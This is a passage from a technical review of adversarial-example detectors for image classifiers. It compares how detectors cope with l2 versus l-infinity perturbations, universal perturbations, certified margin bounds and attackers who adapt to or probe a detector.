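| CSR | the effect of filtering out some frequencies | 98.8% | 18.6% |
| Defend-CLIP | changes in features at different noise levels | 0.1% | 53.9% |

A new loss function lowered CSR's hit rate by 80 points and raised Defend-CLIP's by 54. A researcher who compared an l-infinity attack using one loss with an l2 attack using the other could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the norm. VoteAlign, which trains three small networks and a linear SVM on perturbed images, was hardly affected by the new loss. Wan and Yang did not test it on l2 attacks, so we can infer little from this about how it would handle a change of norm.

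An attack's algorithm can also be easier to identify from a perturbation than its strength. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) trained classifiers to identify the attack behind a perturbed image. When the researchers added four weaker versions of an l2 attack to the data, the accuracy of a classifier using JPEG-based fingerprints fell from 85% to 72%. The classifier recognised that attack reliably only at the largest perturbation limits.

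### When a weaker attack looks like a safer norm

Comparisons between norms are misleading if one limit is much tighter than the other. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that its defence lost less performance under an l2 attack with a limit of 64/255 than under an l-infinity attack with a limit of 8/255. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels in colour, the l-infinity limit would allow perturbations with an l2 norm up to 48 times the l2 limit.

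The paper sensibly attributes the milder losses to a weaker attack and not to any special robustness against l2 perturbations. However, it claims the attack is weaker because an l2 limit spreads the changes over all the pixels, when an l2 limit allows an attacker to concentrate them. The difference in energy is a simpler explanation.

Strength can also make one attack look inherently harder to detect than another. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on the sizes of an image's Fourier coefficients, which are much like the features used by Akhtar and colleagues' SVM. On CIFAR-10, one classifier detected every sampled image perturbed by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, but missed 53% of DeepFool perturbations and 43% of those from the l2 version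 of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The classifiers had trained on the same attacks, so these were not failures to transfer. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner both look for the smallest perturbation that works, while AutoAttack can use perturbations as large as its limit allows. Lorenz and colleagues say AutoAttack is easy to detect because it is too strong. The attacks also differ in algorithm and partly in norm, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

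Classifiers retrained to resist attacks are also sensitive to the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 such classifiers on CIFAR-10 under four norms. One trained against l-infinity attacks ranked first under that norm but in the bottom half under the l0, l1 and l2 norms. Another, trained against l1 attacks, ranked near the top under l0, l1 and l2 but near the bottom under l-infinity.

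Rankings are more informative here than raw accuracy because the usual limits differ in strength. On CIFAR-10, the standard l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an l2 norm of up to 1.74, about 3.5 times the standard l2 limit of 0.5. Scionis and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes instead of relying on a single limit. They also varied the limit while keeping the l2 norm, and 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places in a ranking based on AutoAttack.

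## Detectors designed for unseen attacks, and attackers who adapt

The simplest way to handle an unfamiliar norm type is to train the detector on both types. Other designs rely less on training perturbations or don't use them at all. Most published tests of these designs change the attack but not the norm, so good results on "unseen attacks" may be weak evidence that the designs avoid the losses Akhtar and colleagues found.

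### Training on both norm types

Akhtar and colleagues trained each detector on one norm type, but their results suggest what a defender could gain by running both of a network's detectors and raising the alarm when either one does. The pair misses an image only if both detectors miss it. Its miss rate on each norm type is therefore no higher than that of the detector trained on that type, and its false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates. On a half-perturbed test set of either type,

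$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - E_2 - E_\infty$$

where E₂ and E∞ are the two detectors' error rates in their same-norm tests. For GoogLeNet these are 5.4% and 1.5%, so the pair would be at least 93.1% accurate on both norm types.

| Target network | l2-trained detector, worse norm type | l-infinity-trained detector, worse norm type | Both detectors, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 81.3% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
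| CaffeNet | 97.9% | 84.2% | 95.9% |
| VGG-F | 92.5% | 92.5% | 91.1% |

This calculation assumes that each detector's false alarm rate is the same in every test. Pairing the detectors clearly protects a defender who would otherwise have picked the wrong one for GoogLeNet or CaffeNet. For VGG-F, the extra false alarms could cancel the benefit. The pair also needs two rectifying networks. Co and colleagues combined HyperNeuron's settings for patterns and patches in the same way, raising an alarm if either setting did.

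A single detector trained on both norm types would take less computation to run but might be less accurate. Suppose two independent features follow a standard normal distribution on clean images, l2 perturbations raise the first by 4, and l-infinity perturbations raise the second by 4. A linear detector trained on both types would add the features and score 92.1% on each type, while two separate detectors would score 96.6% if an image is flagged when either one flags it. An SVM with a suitable kernel could learn much the same boundary as the pair. If the two norm types raise some of the same features, mixed training loses less accuracy.

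Neither approach helps with a norm type that the defender left out.

### Building on a pretrained encoder

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, built their detector on CLIP, hoping that features learned from 400 million image-text pairs would be less specific to one attack. "Universal" in the title describes the detector, not the attacks, and all eight attacks in the experiments compute a separate perturbation for each image.

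CLIP's image encoder converts a photograph into a list of features, f. A small trainable network A, called an adapter, adjusts them:

$$f^* = \alpha A(f) + (1-\alpha) f$$

The detector compares the result with CLIP's text features for the labels "Clean" and "Adversarial". Training adjusts the adapter and the prompt around those two words but does not change CLIP's own weights. The detector therefore has 0.59 million trained parameters, compared with 11.18 million for a ResNet-18 detector.

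The detector trains on labelled examples of both classes, so it can still learn features specific to the training attack, even though the paper presents the method as a way of learning what clean images look like.

In the main generalisation test, the researchers trained each detector on face photographs perturbed by one attack and tested it on all eight attacks. The lowest accuracy was 94.5%, for a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method and tested on TIPIM, which hides a person's identity from face recognition. The published accuracy and F1 scores fit a test set in which about 93% of the images were perturbed, so a detector that flagged every image would score about 93%. The same scores imply that this detector caught about 94% of TIPIM images and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones, which would give an accuracy of about 97% if half the images were perturbed.

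These results are good, but the tests probably did not include a change of norm. The paper does not specify a norm, but its limits of 5/255 and 10/255 are typical of l-infinity attacks, and most of the eight attacks are variants of the fast gradient sign method.

### Testing a batch against clean images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images differs statistically from a batch of known clean ones, using features from the target network's second-to-last layer. This method avoids training on perturbations.

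One of its two measures, variance discrepancy, compares how widely the features spread. A Gaussian kernel gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, and the spread V of a batch is 1 minus the average similarity between its images. The discrepancy is

$$\text{VD} = (V_{\text{clean}} - V_{\text{incoming}})^2$$

If the average similarity is 0.60 in the clean batch and 0.75 in the incoming one, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.25, and VD is 0.0225. To decide whether that is unusually large, the program pools the two batches, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates VD. It does this 100 times and flags the incoming batch if the original value exceeds about 95% of the shuffled ones. This limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches without assuming anything about the attack.

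The other measure, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), is based on how stable each image's features are. The program adds faint random noise to the image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two batches. USAD combines the two measures, allowing for the correlation between them.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on per-image attacks under four norms. With CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 target and batches of 50 perturbed images, it detected between 22% and 81% of batches at an l-infinity limit of 1/255, depending on the attack, and at least 84% at 2/255. Its detection of l2 attacks was nearly perfect at limits of 64/255 and above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l-infinity limit of 1/255 allows an l2 norm of up to 55/255, and a limit of 2/255 allows up to 111/255. At similar l2 norms, the l2 attacks were therefore at least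 as easy to detect as the l-infinity attacks. This may be because an l2 attack can concentrate its changes where the network is most sensitive, which disturbs the features more.

The separate measures were less consistent. Under an l1 limit of 10, VD detected 97.7% of batches and PCD only 23.1%, but PCD detected every batch when the attack changed 50 pixels per image. On a vision transformer, VD's detection rate for the fast gradient sign method fell from 81% at a limit of 3/255 to 64% at 8/255, while PCD detected every batch. Even a method that isn't trained on a particular norm can use measures that work better on some norms or attack strengths than on others.

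Zhou and colleagues did not test universal perturbations, which tend to push many images towards the same few labels. This might reduce the spread of the features. VD responds to both decreases and increases in spread, so it could plausibly detect such perturbations.

Batch testing works best when perturbed images arrive together. With an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and 10% of the images perturbed, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 2% perturbed, it flagged only 11% of batches of 1,000. If the perturbed share halves, the test needs roughly four times as many images to be equally reliable, and the clean reference batch has to grow too. The method is therefore much better at detecting an attacker who adds a universal perturbation to every camera frame than one who perturbs an occasional upload.

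A 5% false alarm rate is also easier to tolerate for batches than for single images, but a million clean images in batches of 50 would still cause about 1,000 false alarms. Harmless changes in the data raise this rate. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, VD flagged 9.8% of clean batches and PCD flagged 7.8%.

### Certifying a margin

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that does not depend on how the attacker computed the perturbation. Its detector uses the margin q(x), the gap between the target network's highest and second-highest class scores.

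Suppose a clean image x has the label "cat" and a perturbed copy x + v has the label "dog". The cat score leads the dog score by at least q(x) before the attack and trails it by at least q(x + v) afterwards. The difference between the two scores must therefore change by at least q(x) + q(x + v). If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its vector of scores can change per unit of perturbation, then for l2 perturbations

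$$q(x+v) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|v\|_2 - q(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|v\|_2$$

When a small perturbation produces a wrong label, the margin is small. The defender therefore chooses a radius ε and flags every image whose margin is at most √2Lε, which is 0.42 for L = 1 and ε = 0.3. This catches every successful perturbation within the radius, including universal ones, but it also flags every clean image with a small margin.

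For most networks L is unknown, or the provable bound is too large to be useful. SortNet is an exception because its design ensures that L is at most 1. On CIFAR-10, the certified detector for SortNet caught every successful attack and flagged 10.5% of clean images at a radius of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0.

For ordinary networks, the researchers estimate L separately for each image by measuring how much the margin changes between the image and a copy perturbed by the defender. A refined version also searches for a nearby point with a larger margin. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, both versions caught every l2 attack in the main tests, and the guarantee held for 62% to 83% of them. The refined version flagged about 30% of clean images at a radius of 0.1, 76% at 0.3 and 94% at 0.5.

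The researchers also built an l-infinity version of the refined detector. It caught 99.5% of attacks with a limit of 1.5/255 and all attacks with a limit of 2/255, but flagged 80% and 90.5% of clean images, respectively. They recalculated the detector's distances and constants for the new norm, so this was not a cross-norm test.

Much of the increase in false alarms comes from the size of the new limits. On a CIFAR-10 image, l-infinity limits of 1.5/255 and 2/255 allow l2 norms of up to 0.33 and 0.43. An l2 detector with those radii would cover all the same perturbations, and interpolating between the published l2 results gives it false alarm rates of about 78% and 88%, close to the l-infinity figures. Changing the norm in the formula therefore gained little over enlarging the l2 radius.

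Universal perturbations are usually far larger than any radius in these tests. The common l2 limit of 2,000 on a 0 to 255 scale is 7.8 on the 0 to 1 scale used here. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the detectors already flagged more than half of clean images at a radius of 1.0. Adversarial training can help by increasing the margins of clean images. It cut the refined detector's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 32.2% at a radius of 0.5, but it requires changing the target network.

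### Comparing two sets of neighbours

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) combines a theoretical guarantee with an SVM and tests universal perturbations. Its detector represents each image in two ways and checks whether the image's neighbours are arranged similarly in both.

The two representations are the features inside a neural network and a version of the image with every pixel value rounded to a prime number. On a scale from 0 to 100, a pixel value of 38 becomes either 37 or 41, the primes on either side of it, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. An attack moves an image towards the wrong class in the feature space, but should change its neighbourhood differently in the prime-rounded space.

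The two spaces have different coordinates, so the detector compares distances within each group of neighbours. The squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance between two groups is

$$\text{GW}^2 = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \gamma_{ij}\,\gamma_{kl}\,\big|d_Z(i,k) - d_P(j,l)\big|^2$$

where γ matches points i and k in the feature space with points j and l in the prime-rounded space. If each group has two points, 3 units apart in one group and 5 in the other, the best matching gives a value of 2. The detector calculates this distance for the neighbours' positions and again for their class labels, and adds a direct comparison of the labels. It does so for the nearest neighbours and for a few cluster centres, which gives six features. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel classifies them.

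For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the detector was 97.8% accurate on universal perturbations, while the best of the four older detectors it was compared with reached 66.4%. For a vision transformer, its accuracy was between 93.7% and 98.7% on six attacks other than the standard universal perturbation.

Kaul and colleagues do not state in the main text which attacks produced the SVM's training examples, so these figures may not come from tests on unseen attacks. The tests also do not appear to involve a change of norm for universal perturbations. The paper defines a bounded perturbation by its l-infinity norm, and the universal perturbations had limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255.

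The theory does not fill this gap. It gives a lower bound on the difference between the clean and adversarial distances, but that bound can be zero. The bound's leading term also depends on the perturbation only through the l-infinity norm, so it is the same whether the attacker changes one pixel by ε or every pixel by ε. This makes the bound a poor guide to l2 perturbations.

### When the attacker takes the detector into account

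In all the tests so far, the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about it can look for a perturbation that fools both the target network and the detector. When Metzen and colleagues tried this, the accuracy of their fixed detector fell close to chance. Retraining the detector against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%, still well below its accuracy on ordinary attacks.

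Adapting an attack to evade a detector usually makes the attack weaker. Universal attacks adapted to HyperNeuron regained an average of 53% of their original success, but they fooled the undefended network less often than the original attacks did.

In a linear model, the effect an attack loses by evading the detector depends on ρ, the cosine between the direction that most changes the network's score and the direction that most changes the detector's. If the attacker must leave the detector's score unchanged and the l2 norm is fixed, the largest possible effect on the network's score falls to √(1 − ρ²) of its original value. The attack keeps 87% of its effect when the cosine is 0.5 and 44% when it is 0.9. A detector is thus hard to evade if it measures what makes the attack work, but may be easy to evade if it relies on an incidental trace of the training norm.

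The more recent detectors performed better, though not in every test. The table shows the share of batches that USAD flagged at an l-infinity limit of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and the share of successful attacks that the two margin detectors caught at an l2 radius of 0.1 on ImageNet.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| USAD, batches of 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| USAD, batches of 50 | 100% | 100% |
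| Margin detector, simpler version | 99.5% | 87.4% |
| Margin detector, refined version | 99.7% | 99.0% |

USAD did much better than its parts. An attack adapted to VD alone cut VD's detection rate for batches of 10 from 100% to 18.6%. But USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 when Zhou and colleagues tried a different adapted attack that kept the perturbations very small, so resistance to one adapted attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. A recent detector that examines images one at a time caught none of the images in the small-perturbation test.

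Adapted attacks weakened the margin detectors' guarantee more than they lowered the detection rate. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1, the refined version still caught every adapted attack, but the share covered by the guarantee fell from 75% to 8.5%. A more cautious estimate of L raised that share to 77.5%, but it required more computation and produced about two percentage points more false alarms. If the bound on L is valid for the whole network, as it is for SortNet, no attack within the radius can evade the detector, however much the attacker knows.

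### Keeping the detector secret

A defender might argue that the attacker will not know the detector, since its weights, or even its existence, can be kept private. Kaul and colleagues assume less secrecy than this. Their attacker knows the whole design but not the bits that determine how each pixel value is rounded. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with its own bit, so guessing them all is infeasible.

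The attacker may not need to guess the secret bits. In the paper's tests, attackers who planned for many possible sets of bits reduced the detector's accuracy to between 84% and 90% on three datasets. Both kinds of attacker lacked the true bits, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy depended on keeping them secret.

The effect of the bits also depends on how finely the detector rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, neighbouring primes are up to 8 apart, so a bit can move a pixel by about 20 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image. On a scale from 0 to 10,000, which the paper uses in several examples, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so the two possible roundings differ by less than one level and the bits hide very little about the rounded image.

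Keeping trained weights secret has a similar weakness if attacks transfer between detectors the way universal perturbations often transfer between target networks. An attacker could train a substitute detector from a published description and public photographs. If the detector is built on CLIP, the attacker can download the same encoder. Huang and colleagues' universal perturbation worked on CLIP encoders that were not used to compute it, though they did not test whether it would also disable a CLIP-based detector.

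A detector's secrecy can also weaken with use. If a service visibly rejects flagged images, the attacker learns something about the detector from each rejection. This matters more for universal perturbations than for per-image ones, because an attacker who finds one pattern that passes can keep using it. The defender can limit this leakage by hiding individual decisions, restricting repeated attempts or changing the secret periodically.

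Keeping a detector secret does not prevent an accidental mismatch of norms. The misses of Akhtar and colleagues' l2-trained GoogLeNet detector suggest that an attacker who doesn't know about a detector could sometimes evade it just by choosing the norm it wasn't trained on.
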